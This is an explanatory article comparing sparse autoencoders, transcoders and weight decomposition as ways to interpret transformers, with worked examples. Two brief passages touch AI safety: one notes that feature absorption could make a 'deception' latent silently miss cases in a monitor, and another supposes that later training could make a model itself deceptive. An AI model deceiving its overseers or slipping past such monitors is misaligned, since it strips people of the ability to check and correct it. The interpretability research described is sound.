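# Decomposing Transformer Weights as an Alternative to Sparse Autoencoders

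## Activations, weights and sparse dictionaries in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Researchers usually study transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and usually start by decomposing the network into parts small enough to study one at a time. They can decompose either its weights or its activations. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which are numbers stored in matrices. Activations are the vectors that the network computes while it processes a text, and they differ for every token (a word or piece of a word) of every input. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares weights to a program's source code and activations to its runtime variables.

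A sparse autoencoder decomposes a transformer's activations by writing each one as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Weight decomposition is a newer family of methods that splits the transformer's weight matrices instead.

### The path of one token

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer that makes a convenient example. It has four layers, about 67 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. Given the words "the princess lost", such a model uses its activations at the last position, "lost", to predict the next token, perhaps "her".

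First comes a lookup. The embedding matrix holds one vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the vector for "lost" becomes the starting state of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is the running vector to which every later block adds its output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build their whole account of the architecture on this view, which goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer adds twice, once from an attention block and once from an MLP (multilayer perceptron):

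$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

No block overwrites the stream. After the fourth layer, the vector at "lost" equals its embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks before it. (The formulas omit a rescaling step, called normalisation, before each block.)

Attention carries information from one position to another. The block consists of several heads, six in this model, and each head has four matrices: query, key, value and output. For the current position $i$ and any position $j$ up to and including it,

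$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

where $d_h$, the width of a head, is 128. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a head at "lost" gives "princess" a weight of 0.8, then 0.8 times the value vector of "princess" passes through the output matrix and into the residual stream at "lost". So the query and key matrices settle where information comes from, while the value and output matrices settle what arrives.

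The MLP works on each position alone. It has two matrices with a nonlinear function $g$ between them:

$$n = g(W_{\text{in}}\, x^{\text{mid}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}}) = W_{\text{out}}\, n = \sum_{u=1}^{3072} n_u w_u$$

The input matrix expands 768 numbers to 3,072. The function $g$ moves most negative values towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, and each number $n_u$ it produces is the activation of one neuron. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector $w_u$, a column of the output matrix, to the stream in proportion to its activation, as the sum on the right shows. Each of the four layers has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices, which makes 24 in total. Together they hold about 28 million weights, and the embedding matrix holds nearly all the rest.

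Finally an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at "lost" into one score per vocabulary token, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average over all positions of

$$-\log p(\text{the token that actually came next})$$

When the next token is "her", a model that gave it a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, using natural logarithms, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained has a loss of 2.71 on validation text, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about one in fifteen for the right token.

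### Neurons and superposition

Neurons seem like the obvious parts to study, and there is a mathematical reason to prefer them to arbitrary directions. If two matrices were applied with nothing in between, you could rotate the intermediate vector and undo the rotation in the second matrix without changing the output, so the individual coordinates would not be special. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, a function that acts on each coordinate separately prevents this, so a neuron has a better chance of meaning something by itself.

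Many neurons seem to respond to mixtures of unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* starts its history of the idea with Szegedy and colleagues (2013), who found individual neurons in vision models no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Geva and colleagues (2020) identified an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron in a small language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found many polysemantic neurons in the Pythia language models, and found that sparse combinations of neurons recovered concepts cleanly. For a decade, the common view was that many neurons are polysemantic, but newer work has reopened the question of how interpretable they are.

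The best-known explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suppose that a network represents each feature (a recognisable property of the input) as a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of all features present, each scaled by its strength. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. When directions are only almost perpendicular, a feature that is present also produces a weak signal along the directions of absent features. This interference does little harm if features are sparse (each present on few inputs), because overlapping features seldom occur together and a nonlinearity can filter out weak signals.

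They showed the effect in a network small enough to draw. It had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover all five:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Trained on dense features, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. Trained on sparse features, it kept all five, spread around the plane roughly like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so for directions of length 1 a feature at full strength also appears in the readout of each neighbour at cos 72°, about 0.31, and in that of each far corner at about −0.81. ReLU deletes the negative values and a slightly negative bias $b$ takes care of the 0.31.

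Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition also differs from polysemanticity, although people often confuse the two. A network with exactly as many perpendicular features as neurons has no superposition, but its neurons would still each respond to several features if the features pointed between the neuron axes. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

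### Sparse autoencoders

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a large set, one can try to recover that set from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network for the purpose. In the form that *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives, an encoder maps an activation $x$ to a much longer vector $f$, and a decoder maps $f$ back to an approximation of $x$:

$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

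Each entry of $f$ is a latent (often called a "feature"), and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that can set latents to zero. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix is the dictionary direction of latent $i$, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents plus a constant. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, usually as a multiple of the activation's dimension. For example, a factor of 8 gives 6,144 latents for a 768-dimensional stream.

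The loss has two parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) it is, up to notation,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|f\|_1$$

where $\|f\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, and $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes what would go wrong without each term. An encoder with no reconstruction error to minimise could invent sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation, and one with no L1 penalty could use many small values on every input.

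Researchers usually care about L0, the number of nonzero latents at a given token position. L0 changes in whole steps and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Researchers therefore penalize the L1 norm instead, which *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) calls a "continuous relaxation". Halving a latent and doubling its decoder column lowers the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, which is one reason to hold the decoder columns at a fixed length. Later designs control L0 more directly. JumpReLU lets a value through only above a learned threshold, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) pairs it with a penalty on L0 itself. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, so the researcher fixes L0 in advance. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) notes that reaching a chosen L0 with JumpReLU requires repeated searches over the penalty coefficient, which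 take a lot of compute for large dictionaries.

A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation $x$ and is trained to reconstruct it. It leaves out the computation that produced $x$ and any part of $x$ that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A low loss does not guarantee the right dictionary, because without further assumptions no reconstruction objective can reliably distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. The result also depends on the dictionary's size, since a larger dictionary may replace one broad latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting).

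### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, kept nearly the same auxiliary network and changed its target. A transcoder takes in the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

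The transcoder is a wider, sparser replacement for the MLP layer. Its quality is measured by how much the language model's cross-entropy loss rises when the transcoder is used in place of the MLP.

Researchers developed transcoders to trace connections through the MLP. A typical latent of a sparse autoencoder corresponds to a dense combination of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the link between a latent before the MLP and one after it varies with the input. Between transcoder latents in different layers, the direct link at one token position is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. The dot product is fixed after training, so only the activation depends on the text. The dot product of a latent's encoder vector with each token's embedding similarly gives a score for that token. For one latent in the first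 MLP of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which identifies it as a detector of Polish and similar surnames without running any text through the model.

Dunefsky and colleagues blindly compared 50 transcoder latents with 50 sparse autoencoder latents from Pythia-410M, and judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents interpretable. The gap is too small to rank the two methods, but it suggests that the transcoder's training target reduces interpretability little, if at all.

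A per-layer transcoder of this kind leaves out attention, which the model still computes with its original matrices. It replaces the MLP's two matrices with different ones that approximate their joint effect on the training data.

In the cross-layer version from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ for the predicted MLP output there,

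$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}} x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The dictionaries range from 300,000 latents to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with roughly a hundred active per token. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They used only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with a probability below 80 per cent, so the figure excludes the easy cases.

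To study a single prompt, some researchers add the reconstruction error back as a fixed term and freeze the attention weights $a_{ij}$ at their original values. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, though the researchers caution that the underlying mechanisms may still differ. This method does not explain why the heads attended where they did or how the errors arose.

### Rank-one matrices

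Sparse autoencoders and transcoders bring in new matrices beside the model's own. A weight decomposition divides the existing ones, and the simplest piece available is a matrix of rank one. Two vectors define it completely:

$$(u v^\top)\, x = (v \cdot x)\, u$$

The piece measures how much of the direction $v$ the input contains, and outputs that amount of the direction $u$. It reads $v$ and writes $u$. Whatever the input, the output lies along $u$. Here is a small matrix as the sum of two such pieces:

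$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

Suppose a weight matrix is the sum of two pieces. Piece A reads along (1, 1) and writes along (2, 1), and piece B reads and writes along (1, −1). For the input (2, 2), A reads 2 + 2 = 4 and writes 4 × (2, 1) = (8, 4). B reads 2 − 2 = 0 and writes nothing, so the matrix returns (8, 4). For the input (3, 1), A again reads 4 and writes (8, 4). B reads 3 − 1 = 2 and writes 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2), so the matrix returns (8, 4) + (2, −2) = (10, 2).

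The same matrix can also be split into its two columns, giving one piece that reads (1, 0) and writes (3, 0) and another that reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 2). Computing the output for the input (2, 2) then takes both pieces, whereas the earlier split required only A. Every matrix of rank two or more has infinitely many such splits, and a decomposition method is in effect a rule for choosing among them. Bushnaq and colleagues call the rank-one pieces subcomponents and allow more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, so that the pieces can match features in superposition. In their model, an MLP input matrix has 2,359,296 entries, while two vectors containing 3,840 numbers in total specify one subcomponent of it.

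Suppose the direction (1, 1) stands for "female person". A sparse autoencoder with that direction in its dictionary might show this latent active with strength 4 at the token "princess", which means that the feature is present in that one activation. Piece A describes what the matrix does on every input, which is to turn any amount of (1, 1) into the direction (2, 1). We cannot tell from the feature's presence what the next matrix will do with it, or from piece A alone which texts contain it. A transcoder latent also has a direction it reads and a direction it writes, but these belong to the substitute network and span the MLP's nonlinearity, whereas a subcomponent lies inside a single matrix of the original model.

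### Ablation and KL divergence

Ablation means the removal of some part of a network, followed by a fresh run to see what changes. The removal can take several forms. Dunefsky and colleagues, for a worst-case baseline, replaced an MLP's output with its average over a dataset. With rank-one pieces one can multiply each piece $c$ by a number $m_c$ between 0 and 1, its ablation mask:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top$$

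On the input (2, 2), the output stays at (8, 4) whatever the mask on piece B. On (3, 1), a mask of one half on B changes the output from (10, 2) to (9, 3). The equivalent of L0 here is the number of subcomponents active at one token position.

In a full model the change that matters is the one in the final probabilities, and researchers usually measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the original model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ the distribution after ablation, then

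$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence compares the predictions of two models, and is zero when their distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy loss compares one model's predictions with the actual text, so an ablation can raise the KL divergence without changing the loss. Suppose the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.6, "his" 0.3 and "its" 0.1, and an ablation swaps the last two probabilities. If the next word is "her", the cross-entropy at that position stays at 0.51, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.22.

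## The argument for decomposing weights instead of activations

The argument has four premises:

1. Interpretability should explain how a network computes its outputs, and a list of what its activations represent does not do that.
2. Researchers fit dictionaries to activations from a particular dataset, and a dictionary has a different mathematical form from the model, so some of its latents may be artefacts.
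3. A network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input.
4. Each mechanism corresponds to a vector of weights, and these vectors add up to the network's own weights.

Premises 1 and 2 are criticisms of dictionaries, while weight decomposition depends on both premises 3 and 4. Some researchers have worked on both approaches. Lee Sharkey, for example, co-authored *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and two papers that introduced weight-decomposition methods.

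### Explaining computation

A network computes by applying its weights and nonlinearities to activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, therefore objects that the directions in a dictionary interact with the network's mechanisms "but are not the mechanisms themselves". Getting from latents to mechanisms takes further analysis, which can be laborious, require a lot of compute or depend on the dataset.

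Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting the texts on which it is most active and asking a language model to summarise what they have in common. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that this summary leaves out how suppressing the latent would change the model's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues add that, without an explanation in terms of weights, it is hard to edit the weights with predictable results or to tell how the model's algorithm will perform on inputs unlike the ones studied.

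Plenty of useful work needs only representations, though. To monitor a model for a known property, one can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations. To steer a model, one can add a direction to its activations while it runs. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) mentions that work on internal features has already helped with controlling refusals and detecting unsafe code. Neither seems to require an account of how the model computed the feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out, however, that probes need labelled data and may pick up information that the model never uses.

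So premise 1 is sound for anyone who wants to edit a model or predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. It matters much less to someone who wants to detect a property they can label in advance. That person may not need a dictionary either, since a probe takes less compute to train.

### Feature splitting

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example of feature splitting in which a latent for base64 text (binary data written as ordinary characters) became three latents in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

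"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested what a larger dictionary adds by moving latents one at a time from larger sparse autoencoders into smaller ones. The eight autoencoders were trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small and had between 768 and 98,304 latents. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the small dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the small dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Both happened, so the small dictionaries were incomplete, and the large ones partly redescribed what the small ones already captured.

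Some latents in the large dictionaries each resembled several small-dictionary latents. For example, if activations encode three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents can represent each combination separately, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It decomposed a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task.

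It is debatable how much harm splitting does. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and for some purposes two latents are more useful than one. Composition seems more concerning, because a "blue square" latent may hide that the model handles blue and square separately.

### Feature absorption

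Chanin and colleagues gave the name feature absorption to a worse kind of splitting, in which a latent appears to track a general concept but is silently inactive on some of its instances. They trace it to the sparsity penalty. Take two perpendicular features of length 1: $p$ for "starts with S" and $c$ for the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, $c$ never occurs without $p$. A dictionary with one latent for each can write the activation for "short" as the sum on the left. The sum on the right has the same value:

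$$1 \cdot p + 1 \cdot c \qquad\qquad \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The left-hand solution has two active latents and an L1 norm of 2. The right-hand solution has one active latent, whose decoder direction mixes $p$ and $c$, and an L1 norm of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, so the right-hand solution has the lower loss. The "starts with S" latent must then stay off for "short", and its encoder can do this by using the direction $p - c$, which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short".

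Chanin and colleagues found in a toy experiment that training does produce this solution. They built activations from four perpendicular features and trained a sparse autoencoder with four latents on them. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the more specific latent absorbed the general feature's direction, and the general latent switched off whenever the specific feature was present.

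They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One latent in an autoencoder for layer 3 looked like a detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It was inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. This latent was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's direction as the main latent, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's first-letter answer. When they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, the ablation no longer had a significant effect, so the model relied on the absorbed part.

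No autoencoder from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection matched the probe at identifying first letters. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their evidence covers only spelling, and they set the detection thresholds by inspecting examples. But they probably underestimate the problem, because they counted only cases where a single latent dominated and the main latent was completely off. Absorption is a serious defect in a monitor, because someone reading the label "starts with S" wouldn't know that "short" is an exception. The same could happen with a latent labelled "deception".

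### Seeds, data and reconstruction error

If latents are real parts of a model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match in the other run. Two runs shared 30 per cent of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent of about 33,000 on Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one run. Many of the unshared latents had good explanations, so a latent can be easy to interpret without being reproducible.

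Some dictionaries are more stable. TopK autoencoders shared fewer features than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, and earlier work on smaller dictionaries of this second type found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared on GPT-2.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got results more favorable to dictionaries in a larger follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the chance that each latent reappears in another run. The average was about 0.75, but they compared only decoder vectors and used a different model and fewer latents, so the increase from 0.42 doesn't measure progress. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them did much less damage to the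 reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

The unstable latents also occupied much the same region of activation space in each run. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so two runs can recover the same plane without recovering any of the same directions. On this account, an unstable latent is an arbitrary axis within a real structure. It is more than noise, but researchers still should not treat the individual latent as a part of the model.

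Heap and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that plausible labels are easy to produce. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap's team trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and automatic interpretation still produced plausible explanations.

An autoencoder's latents also depend on its training text. *Open Problems* describes work in which autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had them. The same review cites two results from 2024 on how much reconstructions lose. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model's loss rose to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions lowered performance by 10 per cent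 when the autoencoders were trained on task data and by 40 per cent when they were trained on the full distribution. A linear function of the original activation can predict much of the reconstruction error, which suggests that dictionaries systematically miss some structure in the activations.

### The mismatch of functional form

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that transcoders and similar methods approximate a layer with functions unlike the ones inside it, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the layer's weights and nonlinearities. This problem would remain even if the dictionary had no reconstruction error.

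Oldfield and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with an example. If a TopK transcoder allows 32 active latents, its output on a given token is a sum of at most 32 decoder vectors (plus a constant). The original MLP in GPT-2 small sums contributions from 3,072 neurons, many of them small and some negative. The two can produce nearly the same vector through quite different computations. The mismatch is even greater for a sparse autoencoder, which does not model the layer's function at all.

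Attention is a further difficulty because a representation may be spread over several heads. *Open Problems* notes that it is not obvious how to apply dictionaries in such cases.

### Dictionaries in practical use

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on practical tasks. Oldfield and colleagues cite papers in which they did worse than baselines at probing, unlearning and steering. *Open Problems* says that, more often than not, there is no small set of latents for the concept a researcher wants. The reason is unclear. The dictionary may be too small, its training data may be too narrow, or the model may not represent the concept the way a person would.

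The review also reports a success for sparse autoencoders, a single latent that indicated whether sentences were grammatically acceptable more accurately than the official labels of CoLA, a standard benchmark. Gerasimov and colleagues assembled dictionaries from latents that reappear across seeds, then trained them briefly. These dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as standard ones and remained competitive on SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, so seed dependence looks at least partly fixable.

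None of these tests included weight components. A dictionary losing to a linear probe is a disappointing result, but it doesn't show whether decomposing weights would have done any better.

### Replies from the dictionary side

Nested dictionaries, often called Matryoshka dictionaries, change the training objective. The latents have a fixed order, and the first few hundred, for example, must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, as must the first few thousand, and so on up to the whole dictionary. In the "short" example, suppose the first group contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the general latent is active, the group reconstructs $p$ and misses $c$, for a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the group misses both and the error is 2. The objective therefore favors keeping the general latent active, which counteracts absorption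 at least in this simple case. Gerasimov and colleagues mention a 2025 method of this type that made latents more consistent between runs. However, a nested dictionary still decomposes activations, and its form is no closer to the model's than an ordinary dictionary's is.

Oldfield and colleagues address the form directly with a layer they call a Mixture of Decoders. It keeps the hidden neurons of an MLP dense, as in the original, and makes the choice of decoder sparse:

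$$z = g(Ex), \qquad \text{MxD}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n W_n z$$

Here $E$ is an encoder matrix, $g$ the same kind of nonlinearity as in the original MLP, and each $W_n$ a complete decoder matrix, or expert. A gate reads $x$ and sets all but $K$ of the numbers $a_n$ to zero. For GPT-2 small there are 21,490 experts, and storing a separate matrix for each would take about 51 billion numbers. So every expert is a variant of one shared decoder $D$:

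$$W_n = \text{diag}(c_n)\, D$$

where $c_n$ is a list of 768 factors that rescale the coordinates of the output. If none of the factors is zero, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$. A single active expert can therefore produce a much wider range of outputs than a single transcoder latent, which can only write along one direction.

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers for four models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, the mixtures preserved the language model's loss better than transcoders of about the same size, and their reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller. On 34 probing and steering tasks, they did about as well as transcoders. These results weaken the claim that sparse replacements must be inaccurate. They only partly answer the complaint about form, because the layer has the general shape of the original but not its weights. $E$, $D$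 and the gate are new matrices fitted to the MLP's outputs on 480 million tokens of web text. An expert is also larger than a latent, with a full matrix to interpret, and the method does not cover attention.

Liu and Deng leave the dictionary as it is and interpret it through the model's weights. For a latent with encoder vector $e$ and decoder vector $d$, they compute:

- the dot product of $e$ with each token's embedding, which indicates the input tokens that activate the latent;
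- the dot product of $d$ with each token's unembedding vector, after normalisation, which indicates the output tokens that the latent promotes;
- the products of $d$ with the query and key matrices of the next layer, which indicate how the latent affects attention there.

Dunefsky and colleagues had already used the first of these on transcoders, as in the Polish surnames example. Liu and Deng apply all of them to sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 without running any text through the model. They then check the results by ablation.

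In the two Gemma models, about 24 and 26 per cent of latents promoted a coherent group of output tokens. These shares depend on the cutoffs for three measures, each set at the median for one chosen layer. If the measures were unrelated, 12.5 per cent of latents at that layer would have passed all three. The ablations are more informative. Liu and Deng paired each passing latent with a similar one that had failed, and removing the passing latent had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. In a similar test on attention, removing latents identified from the weights as important for queries changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing their counterparts, based on the median in each comparison.

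A dictionary latent can have a definite computational role that weights can reveal, so dictionaries are not only about representation. But the latents still come from the dictionary, so the problems of splitting, absorption and seed dependence remain. The method also follows only the most direct paths through the model.

### How much of the network an input needs

Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume premise 3. Without it, they reason, a network would have no distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, and nobody could decompose it into functional units. They do give reasons to think that some weights are idle at any moment. A weight matrix may read directions that are absent from the current activation, and when a neuron is off, the weights on either side of it have no effect.

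*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a fact such as "the sky is blue". The network may store the fact in many neurons across several layers, but the paper argues that a single vector in the space of all weights implements it. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on text that requires the fact, while removing the vector should not affect the output on any other text.

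A fact about the sky is a favourable example because it is useful for predicting few texts. Sceptics suspect that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens. Examples might include the circuits a model uses to write a deceptive character who is trying not to get caught, or to steer a story towards a happy ending. Such a circuit might be useful on one in 10,000 tokens of pretraining text, which is still fairly sparse. But if later training made the model itself deceptive, the circuits it uses to write deceptive characters could be active much more often. A broader doubt is that transformers do not look very sparse inside. However, the world that the text describes may have a sparse explanation, and if it does, a model that predicts the text well might have one too.

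A decomposition can include a component that every token needs, because it adds only one to the number of components active on each token. Oldfield and colleagues found something similar in their mixtures, each of which learned one shared expert for a common base transformation, leaving the other active experts free to specialise. But if the network needed many frequently used components at once, the list for each input would be too long to explain much.

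Dictionary learning makes a similar assumption, that sparse latents are the most interpretable. *Open Problems* doubts that this is always true, and cites feature splitting and absorption as signs that the assumption fails when training pushes too hard for sparsity. A weight decomposition that rewards using few components could have the same problem. The requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination helps protect against this, and Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than in transcoders.

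### Adding up through nonlinearities

Braun and colleagues arrange all of a network's weights in one long vector and look for mechanisms as vectors in the same space. A mechanism should lie somewhere between the zero vector, which does nothing, and the full vector, which does everything the network does. Because a vector in this space can have nonzero entries in any weight matrix, one mechanism can span several neurons, heads or layers. In their experiments, they did not decompose the biases (constants that a layer adds) and treated them as a component that is active on every input.

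It is easy to find vectors that add up to the weights. A list of the network's neurons with their weights will do. Premise 4 has to mean something stronger, that the parts of some such sum work as separate mechanisms. Inside a single matrix there is no obstacle, because the output of the matrix is exactly the sum of its parts' outputs. A nonlinearity breaks this rule. Suppose that two components, A and B, contribute 2 and −3 to the input of a ReLU neuron:

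$$\text{ReLU}(2) + \text{ReLU}(-3) = 2, \qquad \text{ReLU}(2 - 3) = 0$$

B produces nothing by itself, but when A is present, B lowers the neuron's activation from 2 to 0, so B's effect depends on A. Parts of successive matrices also interact when multiplied, even without a nonlinearity. If two successive matrices each have two parts, their combined output has four terms, one for each pairing of a part from the first with a part from the second.

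The components sum to the network's weights, but their separate outputs do not sum to the network's output, because the network is nonlinear. Weight decomposition therefore removes components from the weights and reruns the whole model with its nonlinearities in place. It has to assume that each input needs only a limited set of components, and that the output stays nearly the same whichever of the others are present. Nonlinearities sometimes help these assumptions hold. In the five-feature toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained, ReLU and a negative bias remove the interference from absent features, so the weights that read those features do not affect the output.

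The choice of components also depends on data. Braun and colleagues look for the fewest components that reproduce the network's behaviour on its training distribution, so a different set of texts could produce a different split. The objection that dictionaries depend on their dataset therefore applies here too, but less strongly, because the components must still add up to the original weights. The decomposition cannot leave out part of the network the way a dictionary leaves out its reconstruction error.

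The assumption is easy to get wrong for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions. The first has a score of 0, and the second has a score of 20, with two components contributing 10 each. With both components present, the second position receives practically all the attention. Removing either one still leaves it with 99.995 per cent, but removing both reduces its share to 50 per cent. A test that removed one component at a time would therefore class both as unneeded.

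## Neurons, singular vectors and sparse factors as units

An MLP is already divided into neurons. Each neuron has a row of the input matrix and a column of the output matrix, so together the neurons account for every weight in both. Identifying them requires no training and no choice of dictionary size or random seed. If most neurons had a single recognisable function, there would be much less reason to learn other components for the MLP.

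### The neuron audit

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He works at Goodfire, which also develops weight decomposition. He helped establish the view he now rejects through a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which found only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

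His new headline figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Like most recent models, it has gated MLPs, in which two input rows control each neuron:

$$n_u = \text{SiLU}(g_u \cdot x)\,(p_u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the factor with $g_u$ acts as a gate. The factor with $p_u$ can have either sign, so when the gate is open the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of its output vector. These two cases are the neuron's poles. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and that another 7 per cent have two related functions. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

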